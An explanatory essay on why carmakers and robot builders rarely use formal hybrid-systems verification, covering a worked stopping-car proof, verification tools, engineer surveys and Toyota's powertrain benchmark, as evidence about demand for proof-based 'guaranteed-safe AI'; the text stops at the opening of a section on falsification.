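# Why Industry Rarely Uses Hybrid-Systems Verification, and What That Suggests About Demand for Guaranteed-Safe AI

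## What a hybrid-systems proof shows, and how firms check controllers without one

Hybrid-systems verification uses mathematical proof to show that a digital controller keeps a physical machine within safe limits. A hybrid system mixes discrete steps, such as software decisions, with continuous physical change, such as motion. Examples include cruise controls, autopilots, warehouse robots and thermostats. Researchers have had tools for proving such systems safe since the 1990s, yet most makers of cars, aircraft and robots still check their controllers by simulation and testing. Some AI researchers propose "guaranteed-safe AI", under which nobody would deploy an AI system until a verifier had checked a proof that its behaviour meets a safety specification in a model of the world. Hybrid-systems verification also uses a model, a specification and a verifier, so its record with industry is some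 evidence about who would want guaranteed-safe AI.

### The stopping car

Suppose a car on a straight road has a stationary obstacle ahead. Its position and speed change continuously, according to the equations of motion. Once per control cycle, its software reads the speed and the distance left and chooses to accelerate or brake. That choice holds until the next cycle.

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the "plant", and the equations that describe it the plant model. The controller and plant model together form a closed loop, because the decision to brake changes the car's motion, and the motion changes the next sensor reading. Only an analysis of the closed loop can determine whether the car hits the obstacle. A controller-only analysis leaves out the car's motion, but it can show that the software never divides by zero, or that it always orders braking when a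 certain test fails.

The example is a standard one. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, develops it for a car approaching a stoplight, and Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a version for robots that drive along curves. Let v be the car's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two runs of the controller. The car may accelerate for one more cycle only if the distance left is at least

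v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

and otherwise it must brake.

The first term is the distance the car needs to stop from its present speed, and the rest allows for the delay. In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole cycle, covering εv + Aε²/2 and reaching speed v + Aε. It then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and expanding the square gives the rule. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) keeps the sum unexpanded and subtracts w² from the square to handle an object moving ahead at speed w.

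A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s covers 2.01 m during one cycle of acceleration and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs 40.8 m to stop, so the rule requires 42.8 m. A rule with only the first term would require 40 m, which is too little. A car 41 m from the obstacle would pass that test, accelerate for one cycle, and then need 40.8 m to stop with 39.0 m left.

The rule covers one cycle, but a proof has to cover all of them. It does this with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the system can make false. Here the invariant is that the distance left is at least v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop. While the car brakes, the distance left and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so the invariant stays true. It also stays true while the car accelerates, because the rule allows acceleration only when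 there is enough room to accelerate for a full cycle and still stop, and a shorter cycle needs less. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the car never passes the obstacle.

The proof outlined above holds for every speed and every value of A, b and ε. It also covers many controllers, because the model doesn't specify whether the car accelerates when the rule permits it. Engineers can later rewrite the part of the software that makes this choice without repeating the proof.

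### What the proof leaves out

Suppose the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s² because the road is wet or the pads are worn. With 42.8 m left, the car accelerates for one more cycle, as the rule permits. It then needs 68.0 m to stop, or 70.0 m in all, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). The proof is still correct, but it applies to a model car that brakes at 5 m/s².

Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that taking a verified model of a bouncing ball, renaming the file "car" and proving it again makes no actual car safer. Platzer adds that the model was poor even for balls, because it assumed that a ball loses no speed when it bounces.

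A wrong assumption about the surroundings can be harder to spot than a wrong number in the plant model. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives the example of a controller that brakes only when the car could reach the obstacle within the next cycle, ignoring the braking distance. With the numbers above, the car could keep accelerating until it was about 2 m from the obstacle. The proof still succeeds because the model discards every run in which the obstacle is closer than the car's braking distance, in effect moving the obstacle out of the way after each step.

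The requirement to be proved also has to be chosen carefully. A car that never moves satisfies "never pass the stoplight", so Platzer's 2012 survey pairs the safety statement with a second one, that the car can get past any given point if the light is far enough ahead. With moving obstacles, "safe" itself has to be defined, since no robot can prevent someone from driving into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several properties of different strength. Under "passive safety", the robot is never moving when a collision happens. It could still stop where an oncoming vehicle has no chance to avoid it, so they also prove a stricter version in which the robot leaves others enough room to brake.

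ModelPlex, a method from Platzer's group, partly closes the gap between model and machine. It derives from the proof a small monitor program that runs on the machine, compares measurements with what the model allows, and switches to a safe fallback when they disagree. Such a monitor would stop a faulty controller from accelerating too late. It would help less with the weak brakes, which show up only when the car brakes. By then, braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s, the car needs 66.7 m to stop. Engineers have to test the rest of the gap by experiment. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines validation as a check that the conditions under which engineers proved a property still hold when the real system runs.

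### Reachability analysis, theorem proving and their tools

Proofs about hybrid systems come from two families of methods. One of them, reachability analysis, computes a set that contains every state the model can reach and checks that this set avoids the unsafe states. Suppose engineers know only that a car's speed is between 19 and 21 m/s and its braking deceleration is between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s². In a simulation with the middle values, the car stops after 40 m. The reachable set extends to 49 m, so a car with 45 m of room passes the simulation and fails the analysis.

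*Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, 2011) describes the usual computation. The tool stores the current states as a polyhedron, a flat-faced shape with one dimension for each variable. It moves every corner forward by a short time step, wraps the old and new corners in one larger polyhedron, and pushes the faces outward until the shape also covers everything in between. Repeating this produces a tube that contains every possible motion and may also contain impossible ones. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. If it does contain some, the model may have a real fault, or it may never reach those states.

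Model checking automatically searches all of a model's behaviours for one that breaks a requirement. Reachability analysis extends this older idea to hybrid systems, which have infinitely many states. No algorithm can decide safety for all hybrid systems, so the analysis may never finish, and the computation needed to handle polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Theorem proving builds a machine-checked proof by logical rules, often with human help. In the stopping-car argument, for example, a person proposes the invariant, and the prover checks that it holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it implies safety. This method works for nonlinear motion and doesn't require computing reachable sets, but a person or a search procedure has to find the invariant.

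The tools differ mostly in what the user must supply. The earliest model checker for hybrid systems was HyTech, which works on linear hybrid automata (Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, *HyTech*, 1997). In these models, each variable may change only at rates within fixed bounds. The stopping car does not fit, because its position changes at a rate equal to its speed, which varies. A user would have to divide the speed into bands and give each band its own range of rates. According to another paper by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, the user supplies a text description of the system followed by a list of analysis commands.

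SpaceEx, from 2011, accepts linear differential equations, the form control engineers use most. Alur reports that it could analyse a helicopter controller with 28 dimensions. The car's equations of motion are linear, but SpaceEx also requires linear switching conditions. The stopping rule contains v², so the user has to approximate it with straight lines.

Flow* and CORA also handle nonlinear motion. The bibliography of *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) dates the technique in Flow*, which encloses each curve in a polynomial plus an error band, to 2012, and an introduction to CORA by its developer, Matthias Althoff, to 2015. Users of such tools also have to choose settings, such as the length of the time step. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) points out that these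 settings strongly affect how tight the result is but have no relation to the system under study. An engineer who knows brakes well may therefore not know which values to choose. The paper proposes a way to tune the settings automatically for linear systems.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from 2015, takes the model as a short program containing differential equations. According to Mitsch and Platzer's *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017), the prover works through the routine steps and tries some candidate invariants automatically. It proves a small example without further help if the user has written the invariant into the file. On harder models, the user has to find invariants for the loop and the differential equations, and may have to simplify the final arithmetic by hand, because procedures that can decide it in theory take far too long in practice. When a proof gets stuck, the user must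 also work out whether the model is wrong or the proof can be completed with a hint. Mitsch and Platzer had not yet run experiments on how well their interface supports this work, so their evidence was feedback from students and outside users.

### How firms check a controller instead

Most firms that build such controllers use model-based development. Engineers draw the controller as a block diagram, usually in the commercial program Simulink, and generate the code from it. Because the diagram is executable, they can test it long before any hardware exists.

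Engineers test the controller in stages, moving from the computer to the machine. In simulation, they connect the diagram to a plant model and run it at a chosen speed and distance on a chosen road surface. In software-in-the-loop testing, they replace the diagram with the compiled code, which exposes rounding errors and faults in code generation. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they load the code onto the actual control unit and connect it to a computer that imitates the sensors and the vehicle in real time, which exposes timing and electrical problems. Road tests or flight tests come last. Some teams also use an optimiser to search for simulations that violate a requirement. This technique, called falsification, can find faults but can't prove that there are none.

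In their 2005 conference paper *Hybrid Systems in Automotive Electronics Design*, Balluchi, Benvenuti and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli describe this process at the suppliers that build control units for car makers. The work follows a V model, going down from specification through control design to components, then up through testing and integration. A single unit might run up to three hundred control algorithms and share about a hundred signals with other units. To validate an algorithm, designers used their experience to think up critical manoeuvres, simulated them at length, and then varied the parameters that seemed most delicate. Balluchi and colleagues thought the results were unsatisfactory and the simulations expensive.

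This process has one clear advantage over a proof, which is that it includes physical tests. Mitsch and colleagues note that simulation and proof both depend on a model of the physics, while testing runs the real robot in a real environment. In the stopping-car example, a proof, simulation or hardware-in-the-loop rig that assumes braking of 5 m/s² misses the weak brakes, but a single emergency stop on a wet test track reveals them.

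The disadvantage of tests and simulations is that each run shows only one scenario, and Platzer's 2012 survey observes that no finite set of tests can cover the infinitely many situations a hybrid system may meet. How much that matters depends on the error. A controller using the cruder rule, which required only v²/(2b), first brakes when that condition fails, and by then the car can no longer stop in time. Any simulated run in which the car keeps accelerating towards the obstacle until that point ends in a crash, so a firm would find the mistake quickly. A proof is worth the effort for errors that need a rare combination of speed, timing and mode, and an engineer cannot easily tell beforehand how many of those there are.

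Firms already have executable models, but Alur writes that feeding them to verification tools has proved difficult. Commercial modelling languages have so many features, and no standard mathematical definition of what they mean. An engineer who wants a proof therefore often has to write the model a second time.

### Early expectations and an early verdict

Alur, one of the originators of hybrid automata, lists three reasons why researchers could expect industrial demand: automatic verification had recently found real bugs in hardware protocols and device drivers, car and aircraft firms already used models in design, and software that can kill people needs high assurance.

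The 2005 paper by Balluchi and colleagues is an early account of why demand had not followed. They belonged to a research group in Rome and to universities, and they thanked engineers at Ford, the supplier Magneti Marelli and the vehicle maker CNH for discussions. The paper gives the judgement of researchers close to industry and is not based on a survey of firms. They favoured hybrid methods and hoped to see them spread, which makes the unfavourable parts easier to believe.

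They concluded that hybrid methods were in general "still not mature enough" for the industry's design processes. They cited successes in the literature, including throttle control and adaptive cruise control. But most of the analytical techniques for designing controllers were complex, required people trained in hybrid systems, and took a long time to apply, which made them impractical for the usual staff of a car project. New product generations came every two or three years. To their knowledge, no tool on the market offered formal verification for both continuous and discrete requirements. The systems were also large, and a detailed model of a car's driveline had up to 6,048 combinations of discrete states and 12 continuous variables. They called for training and for efficient tools integrated with the ones engineers already used.

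Six years later, Alur could point to case studies on vehicle platoons, aircraft collision avoidance and adaptive cruise control, but he still found that the embedded-software industry's commitment was "limited to exploratory projects" with academics. He contrasted this with Intel's investment in formal verification of hardware and Microsoft's in automatic analysis of software. Each company had a specific class of errors that verification could largely eliminate, such as deadlocks in the protocols that keep a chip's memory caches consistent. Alur advised finding a similar class of errors that designers of hybrid systems routinely make. Failing that, he thought verification might enter industry through certification, for example of software for medical devices.

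CORA and KeYmaera X followed within four years. Both were research software without commercial support, but engineers could now use them to attempt a proof. Most makers went on simulating and testing. The lack of tools partly explains why makers relied on those methods in 2005, but it explains much less of why they have continued to do so.

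## What engineers say in surveys and interviews

Researchers have surveyed or interviewed engineers several times about how they check safety-critical control software and why they prove so little about it. Almost none of the questions mention hybrid systems. Most concern "formal methods", which Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol define in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* as mathematics-based techniques for specifying, developing and verifying software and hardware. Hybrid-systems verification is a small part of that field, and engineers may have different reasons for avoiding it than for avoiding formal methods in general.

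A 2018 poll by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), the worldwide association of control engineers, comes closest to asking engineers directly about hybrid-systems verification. It asked IFAC's Industry Committee, about 80 people who have mostly spent their careers in industry, to rate the impact of a list of control technologies. For hybrid dynamical systems, 11% saw a high impact and 68% saw a low impact or none (IFAC, 2019). For PID control, the simple feedback rule in most industrial controllers, 91% saw a high impact. Looking five years ahead, a third expected hybrid systems to have a high impact and another third expected little or none.

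The members rated hybrid systems as a way of designing controllers, so some could have given a low mark and still valued proofs. IFAC also does not state how many of the 80 replied. Still, a verifier needs a hybrid model, and few firms will have one if hybrid models play little part in their design.

### What engineers do when simulation is not enough

Engineers already know that simulation has limits. In *Perceptions on the State of the Art in Verification and Validation*, Zheng, Julien and colleagues studied cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts closely with physical processes. They invited 82 researchers who had published on real systems of this kind and received 25 replies, ten of them from people who also called themselves developers. They then interviewed nine people in charge of real projects, including autonomous vehicles, a heart pump and a network for monitoring a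 large bridge. The paper has no date but cites work from 2014.

All but one of the survey respondents used simulation, and all but one disagreed that simulation alone is sufficient. One interviewee said that simulation could expose only a very small fraction of the problems that appear on deployment.

The engineers usually made up for the shortcomings of simulation by testing the physical system. Of those who answered, 91% agreed that the state of the art is to run the system live, watch what it does, adjust the hardware and software, and run it again. Most interviewees described working this way, for example by filming robots or reading printed sensor values by hand. Dissatisfaction with simulation is therefore weak evidence of demand for proof, since engineers can respond to it with more physical testing.

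A majority of the respondents had nevertheless used formal methods. When asked which model checkers they used, 54% named Spin, 46% NuSMV and 46% UPPAAL. The exact percentages correspond to seven, six and six people out of 13, so probably about a quarter of the 25 respondents used each tool. Spin and NuSMV search the discrete states of a design. UPPAAL adds clocks, so it could check that the stopping car's controller runs at least once every ε seconds. None of the three can represent the car's speed as it brakes, so none can analyse the closed loop. Zheng and colleagues note that respondents applied such general-purpose checkers to very small, specific pieces of their systems. Respondents also used other, mostly domain-specific checkers, which could include a hybrid tool.

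*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a larger survey, which ran from April to June 2019. The 110 respondents had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based development. Of those who named an industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation and only 9% in cars. The verification questions came near the end, when only about a third of respondents were still answering.

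Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues report 30% for testing, 24% for simulation, 20% for manual review and 10% for automated model analysis as ways of checking models. For checking autonomous components, the figures were 20% for simulation-based testing, 19% for unit and integration testing, 18% for manual review and 3% for automated model analysis.

They present these figures as shares of respondents, but that can't be right. The first question had 37 respondents, so three people would be 8% and four would be 11%, and no number of people would be 10%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figures are probably shares of all the boxes ticked. They fit a total of 50 ticks exactly, which would mean that five of the 37 people, or 14%, used automated model analysis. They also fit 80 ticks, which would mean that eight people, or 22%, used it. The method is still rare, but perhaps twice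 as common as the printed 10% suggests.

Answers to a separate question support that reading. Eight of 33 respondents (24%) had used any tool to verify their models. They named tools including Simulink Design Verifier, CoCoSim, UPPAAL and PRISM, which checks probabilistic models. None of these computes the states a general plant model can reach, and Zheng and colleagues considered Design Verifier an unlikely candidate for continuous dynamics.

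Academic work on robots has the same gap. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) covers 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to mobile robots. Of these, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. Most (117) modeled the system as discrete states and transitions, and only 12 modeled it with differential equations.

The search probably missed some hybrid work, because its terms included "model checking" and "theorem proving" but not "reachability", and it covered Springer only through the first 999 Google Scholar results. The number of papers on a method is also a poor measure of its use in practice. But the difference between 117 and 12 is large, and an engineer who reads this literature will mostly find methods that leave out the motion.

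Going from common practice to a closed-loop proof therefore takes two steps. The first is from testing to any formal method, and a fair number of the respondents had taken it for some small part of their system. The second is from discrete models to models that include the physics, and the answers contain hardly any sign of it. Unfamiliarity with formal methods in general might explain why engineers don't take the first step, but it can't fully explain why people who already use model checkers don't take the second.

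### Lack of expertise

The reason interviewees give most often is the expertise required. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions and analysed 29 of the interviews. The interviews covered theorem proving for program code, mostly in areas such as cryptography and operating systems, where there is no physical system to model. Nineteen of the 29 said the work demands a lot of expertise, twelve described a steep learning curve, and nine said it takes a different way of thinking from ordinary programming.

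Most of these interviewees were specialists, and 17 of the 30 had helped build the tools they used. They knew what the work involves, but they were partly judging what other engineers could learn.

"Expertise" includes the ability to read formal notation. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, all of whom had at least some background in formal methods. Of these, 18 found formal notation hard to understand and 14 found it easy. Among the 11 who rated themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. One verification expert said that even very experienced engineers can struggle to tell what a formula in temporal logic, which describes the order of events over time, means for a particular system.

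Engineers also have to interpret what the tool reports. In the Bosch setting, a model checker tests whether the requirements on the components together guarantee the requirement on the whole system. If they don't, it prints the violated formula and a sequence of states that violates it. Kaleeswaran and colleagues gave 13 of the engineers such a printout for an airbag system, and four identified all the conflicting requirements. The engineers then received an automatically written explanation for a different system, an electronic power steering unit, and nine identified all the conflicts.

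The study had no control group, so practice on the first task may account for part of the gain, and the researchers were testing their own method. But the participants found the steering system harder than the airbag, which should have lowered the second score. The result suggests that better presentation can replace some of the expertise these tools now require.

Writing the requirements and the model is harder to automate. One Bosch systems engineer said there are "only few engineers at Bosch who want to do that". Another participant doubted that easier notation would help much, because anyone who can build a formal model can also cope with the notation. A safety engineer ranked requirements by how hard their mistakes are to spot. Plain logical conditions were easiest, requirements about the order of events were harder, and those about continuous behaviour were hardest. That ranking is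 one person's opinion, but it puts hybrid systems at the difficult end.

The last skill is completing the proof, which twelve of the 29 interviewees in the study by Brugger and colleagues called one of the hardest parts. Hybrid proofs need a rarer mix of skills, because control engineers know differential equations and logicians know invariants, but few people learn both. Eight interviewees hoped AI would write specifications and proofs. That could remove much of the proof work, but someone would still have to judge whether the model of the machine is accurate.

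Training a few specialists may not be enough either. Fifteen of the 29 found it difficult to communicate with colleagues who don't know verification. A safety engineer at Bosch said that system designers, software developers and testers all have to understand the method before investing in it makes sense.

Expertise also mattered in other surveys. Brugger and colleagues report that experts in the 2020 survey named lack of expertise among the main obstacles, along with tool usability and performance. Garavel and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 31 people from nine aerospace organisations, in which the top three barriers concerned education, software tools and the industrial environment. They also warn, without giving figures, that the supply of experts may be falling because firms are moving engineers with this training to artificial intelligence and universities are shrinking their courses.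 In the largest survey, *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020), the 216 participants were inclined to use formal methods if they had enough training and tool support, according to the Bosch researchers' summary.

Lack of expertise may not be the underlying cause. Control theory and Simulink also take a long time to learn, but firms hire or train people for them because they can't design products without them. Firms could do the same for verification if proofs saved them enough money or prevented enough accidents. The shortage of experts may therefore be as much a result of low demand as a cause of it. Trained people don't use the methods freely either. One interviewee in the study by Zheng and colleagues wanted to use UPPAAL but had to cut the input to a very small set because the number of states exploded, and concluded that model checking did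 not fit the project's needs.

The best evidence that expertise affects the choice of tools on its own comes from a Bosch systems engineer who compared Astrée, Polyspace and QA-C, three programs that search source code for defects without running it. The engineer said that Astrée and Polyspace find more than QA-C, but many projects use QA-C because people with no knowledge of formal methods can operate it easily. The stronger tools were already available to these projects. The engineer advised keeping the formal part away from users. That works for code analysis, where the tool supplies the standard properties to check, such as the absence of division by zero. It is much harder for a closed-loop proof, which needs a plant model and a safety requirement that only the firm can supply.

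### The other reasons side by side

The three studies that asked most directly about obstacles covered different work, so each one gives more weight to some reasons than to others.

| Reason | Zheng and colleagues: cyber-physical systems, 25 replies | Brugger and colleagues: software proof, 29 interviews | Kaleeswaran and colleagues: formal requirements at Bosch, 41 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3 of 10 developers could not correctly define verification and validation | 19 raised it | 18 found notation hard, 14 easy |
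| Modelling the physics | Almost half named it as an open challenge | No plant models involved | One comment on continuous behaviour |
| Unclear or difficult requirements | No figure | 11 said proof needs well-defined requirements | 30 found conflicting requirements hard to identify |
| System size and tool speed | Over a quarter named scalability | 16 worried about speed | All 4 who thought real-world use only "possibly" feasible named scalability |
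| Keeping proofs up to date | No figure | 12 raised it | No figure |
| Cost against benefit | Developers divided | 10 raised it | A few comments |

The counts aren't comparable across the table. Brugger and colleagues counted topics that came up in open conversation, so the 19 people who didn't mention cost versus benefit may still have doubted that the benefit was worth the cost. The Bosch engineers mostly chose a point on a scale, which produces higher counts because everyone has to answer.

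Modelling the physics is the only one of these reasons that is specific to closed-loop proof. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, 70% agreed that the lack of a formal connection to models of physics is a key gap. The interviewees, who were closer to real projects, seemed less troubled by it. Zheng and colleagues were surprised that the interviewees tended not to think deeply about formal models of the physical system. One abstracted the physics away, and another said that very accurate models take so long to create that they aren't useful. Researchers may therefore see the lack of these models as a bigger problem than developers do, or developers may have decided that the models take too much work to build.

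Unclear requirements are a problem for any kind of proof. Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said that when nobody can state exactly what the software should do, there is nothing definite to prove. The stopping car is an easy case because "never hit the obstacle" is precise, but driving considerately in heavy traffic is much harder to express as a formula. In the survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, developers specified autonomous components in natural language more than twice as often as in any formal notation. For 57% of the components, they also reported moderate or major difficulty with an uncertain environment.

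Twelve of the 29 interviewees mentioned the upkeep of proofs. When the code changes, someone has to repair the proof, and eight people complained of proofs that fail after trivial edits. They advised verifying code that has stopped changing, which is awkward for car suppliers because their products change often. Hybrid proofs may need less upkeep when only a number changes. Fitting different brakes to the stopping car, for example, only means putting a new number into the rule. But a change in the form of the equations, such as adding a delay before the brakes respond, would require a new proof. No survey has covered how often either kind of change happens.

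Ten interviewees doubted that the benefits of verification justify the effort, which one Bosch verification engineer thought was "probably too high in relation to the benefit". This objection overlaps with the others, because training, modelling, formal requirements and proof upkeep all take effort, but it also raises the question of how large the benefit is. Twelve interviewees described projects in which verification had found real errors, and 22 said the decision to use it should depend on how critical the software is. A verification expert at Bosch reported that even small state machines for switching autonomous-driving functions on and off could contain critical errors that test runs and simulation would never have found. Those errors were in discrete logic, which a model checker can handle without a plant model, so they don't show that modelling the physics as well would be worthwhile.

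### Who answered

Researchers supplied many of the answers about industry. Zheng and colleagues sent their survey only to people who had published papers, though their interviewees ran real projects. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues wrote to industrial contacts and to more than 300 people who had published on autonomy. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 people, 21 of whom worked in universities or the public sector, although nearly all the interviews covered at least one project with an industrial partner. Researchers may stress obstacles that research can remove, such as slow tools, more than those it can't, such as a manager who sees no reason to pay.

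People who like formal methods were also more likely to take part. The clearest case is the 2020 survey, for which Garavel and colleagues invited 170 selected experts. Of these, 130 replied, including three Turing Award winners. When asked whether anyone can design trustworthy systems without formal methods, 62% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". Car and aircraft makers that rely on testing would presumably disagree. The survey did not collect respondents' backgrounds, so nobody can separate the answers from industry from the rest.

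The Bosch survey has a milder version of the same problem. It is the most useful of these studies on industrial opinion because it reached working engineers, but they all had some knowledge of formal methods. Of the 41, 34 thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development. That is an opinion about what is possible, and 13 of the 34 chose the weakest of the three positive answers. One safety engineer who was sympathetic to the idea had seen it fail "too many times in industry".

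Both biases should make formal methods look more popular than they are, so industry probably uses them less than these surveys suggest. The surveys are less reliable on why engineers avoid formal methods, because the answers come mainly from people who have learned the methods and stayed interested in them. The samples would rarely include an engineer who tried a tool for a week and gave up, or a manager who refused to fund a trial.

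The samples are also small. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 16 of 23 people (70%) saw a key gap between verification and physics. Even if those 23 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about 85%. The order of the reasons in any one study is therefore uncertain, but expertise is unlikely to come up so often in separate studies by chance.

No study has asked a broad sample of control engineers whether they have tried to prove a closed-loop model safe, how far they got and why they stopped. Interviews with users of Dezyne, a commercial language for verified control software, are closer to industry, but they concern software rather than the physical system it controls. The most direct evidence on the physical side comes from firms that tried to apply the methods to their own controllers.

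## Toyota's powertrain models and the burden of modelling the physics

Toyota made the best-documented attempt by a carmaker to use closed-loop verification. In the 2010s, a group at the Toyota Technical Center in the United States worked on better ways to check powertrain control, the software that runs the engine and transmission. Its members knew the research well, and some invented their own proof methods. Toyota's experience therefore helps to separate the shortage of experts from the difficulty of modelling the physics, two explanations that are hard to tell apart in the surveys.

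### What makes an engine model hard to analyse

The group described its difficulties in a short, undated position paper, *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, which cites work from 2013. Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues accept that simulation can't guarantee a bug-free design. They still advise building on simulation, because industrial plant models have features that proof tools handle badly or not at all.

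One such feature is the look-up table, which engineers use when they have no simple formula for part of an engine's behaviour. They store values at a grid of points and interpolate between them. A reachability tool has to treat each cell of the grid as a separate mode with its own equation. A table with 20 grid points along each side has 361 cells, and two such tables with separate inputs have 130,321 combinations of cells.

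Variable delays cause a different problem. The sensor that measures the mixture sits in the exhaust system, and the time the gas takes to reach it depends on how the engine is running. To predict the next reading, a tool must track all the gas still on its way. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, a survey by the same Toyota group, point out that an exact description in ordinary differential equations would need infinitely many variables. A polyhedron with one dimension per variable can't represent infinitely many.

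Engine models also switch modes often. Whenever the set of possible states straddles a switching condition, the tool has to follow both branches. Other parts of the model may be old code or components whose equations are unknown, so the tool has no equations to work from. Like Alur, the group noted that Simulink diagrams do not always have a precise mathematical meaning, so a proof applies only to a formal translation of the diagram.

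The group also had trouble with requirements. Toyota's engineers wrote theirs carefully, but in prose, and sometimes in terms as general as "reduce exhaust gas emissions". Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) add in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* that requirements in industry are often vague, still changing or unknown.

### Too coarse or too costly

The standard way to handle a complicated model is to build an abstraction, a simpler model that allows everything the original can do and possibly more. If the abstraction is safe, so is the original. Jin and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to build an abstraction of a complex industrial system that was both accurate and sound, meaning that it left out no real behaviour.

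Suppose an engine's air-fuel ratio stays within 1.5% of its target, and the requirement allows 2%. An abstraction that adds 1% of uncertainty makes deviations of up to 2.5% look possible, so the tool reports a violation that would never happen, and an engineer has to investigate the false alarm. Splitting the model into smaller pieces reduces the uncertainty, but each piece adds to the computation.

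Toyota and the software company Maplesoft measured this trade-off on a simplified engine model. *Piecewise-Affine Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* (Deshmukh, Ito and colleagues, 2015) replaced the model's curved equations with many flat pieces, the form that SpaceEx accepts. The throttle and engine speed were already fixed, leaving four variables. With 453 pieces, the typical error in the air-fuel ratio was 1.49, or about 10% of the target of 14.7. With 1,968 pieces, it was still 0.96.

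Another method, which approximated each term of the equations separately, reduced the error to 0.04, but the resulting model had up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ pieces. Many of these were empty, though it was difficult to tell which. The crudest version had only two pieces and an error of 0.18, or 1.2% of the target. That error would use up more than half of a 2% allowance, and a sound proof would have to allow for the largest error, not the typical one. Deshmukh and colleagues compared the models only by simulating them and left the translation into SpaceEx's format for later. Their results show that greater accuracy required far more pieces, but not that a proof was infeasible.

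### The engine benchmark and a partial proof

In April 2014 the group published *Powertrain control verification benchmark* (Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2014), which gave academics a version of the problem to work on. Its models represent an engine and the software that controls its fuel. When the driver opens the throttle, air flows into the intake manifold. The controller estimates how much air will reach the cylinders, injects fuel to match, and then corrects the amount using a sensor in the exhaust. The controller has four modes, for startup, normal driving, high power and sensor failure. It aims for 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel in normal driving and 12.5 to one at high power.

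The benchmark contains three models. Model 1, the most detailed, has look-up tables, delays and switches. Model 2 drops the delays and tables but keeps a controller that updates at fixed intervals, as real software does. Model 3 has polynomial equations and a controller that acts continuously. Most of the requirements limit how far the air-fuel ratio may stray from its target, often after a short settling time. Others limit a quantity added up over the whole run.

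The following year, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues at the University of Illinois published the first proof in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*. They used their own tool, C2E2, to verify Model 3, which has four modes and five continuous variables.

C2E2 runs simulations and bounds how far runs from nearby starting states can differ from them. Suppose a car brakes at exactly 5 m/s² from a speed between 19 and 21 m/s. A simulation from 20 m/s stops after 40 m. If each extra 1 m/s adds at most 4.5 m to the stopping distance, no car in the range travels more than 44.5 m. That bound is too loose to show that every car stops before an obstacle 44.3 m away, so the tool splits the range in half and simulates again from 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. The faster run stops after 42.03 m, and adding a margin of 2.25 m shows that every car stops within 44.28 m. A bound on how quickly neighbouring runs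 can separate is called a discrepancy function. Users of earlier versions of C2E2 had to supply one, which is hard for nonlinear models. The 2015 version computed it from the model's equations.

Each successful proof took between 10 and 12 minutes and about 50 simulations. Duggirala and colleagues proved, for instance, that the ratio stays within 5% of its target in normal mode, and within 2% from one to four seconds after the driver opens the throttle. When they tried stricter limits, such as 2% during startup, C2E2 found a violation in under a minute. Flow*, a tool designed for polynomial models of this kind, could not verify the model.

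The proofs cover only the first 20 seconds of two driving patterns, much less than a driver would do with a car. In one, the engine starts up and changes to normal mode after 9.00 to 9.01 seconds. In the other, it goes on to high power and back. The group dropped the requirements that add up a quantity over time, because C2E2 could not express them. The step from Model 1 to Model 3 had already removed the delays, the look-up tables and the controller's fixed update interval.

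The work also took a lot of manual effort. Fan, Duggirala and colleagues (2015), in *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2*, report that they redrew the Simulink diagram by hand as a state machine. C2E2 could not read the result, so they wrote some of its input files themselves. They also tried several settings for how often the tool should change coordinates before settling on every 3,000 steps. They could do all this because they had built the tool, and an engineer at Toyota would have found it much harder.

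Kapinski and colleagues, Toyota's own group, also tried a proof. They searched for a barrier certificate, a boundary around the safe states that no run can cross. For a model with four variables and a fixed throttle and engine speed, they proved that the air-fuel ratio stays within 10% of its target if the engine starts close to its steady state. Finding the boundary took about 24 minutes and checking it took another 19.

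### Falsification, step by step

The method that Toyota's group tried hardest to bring into use was falsification. It treats the search for a fault as an optimisation problem.

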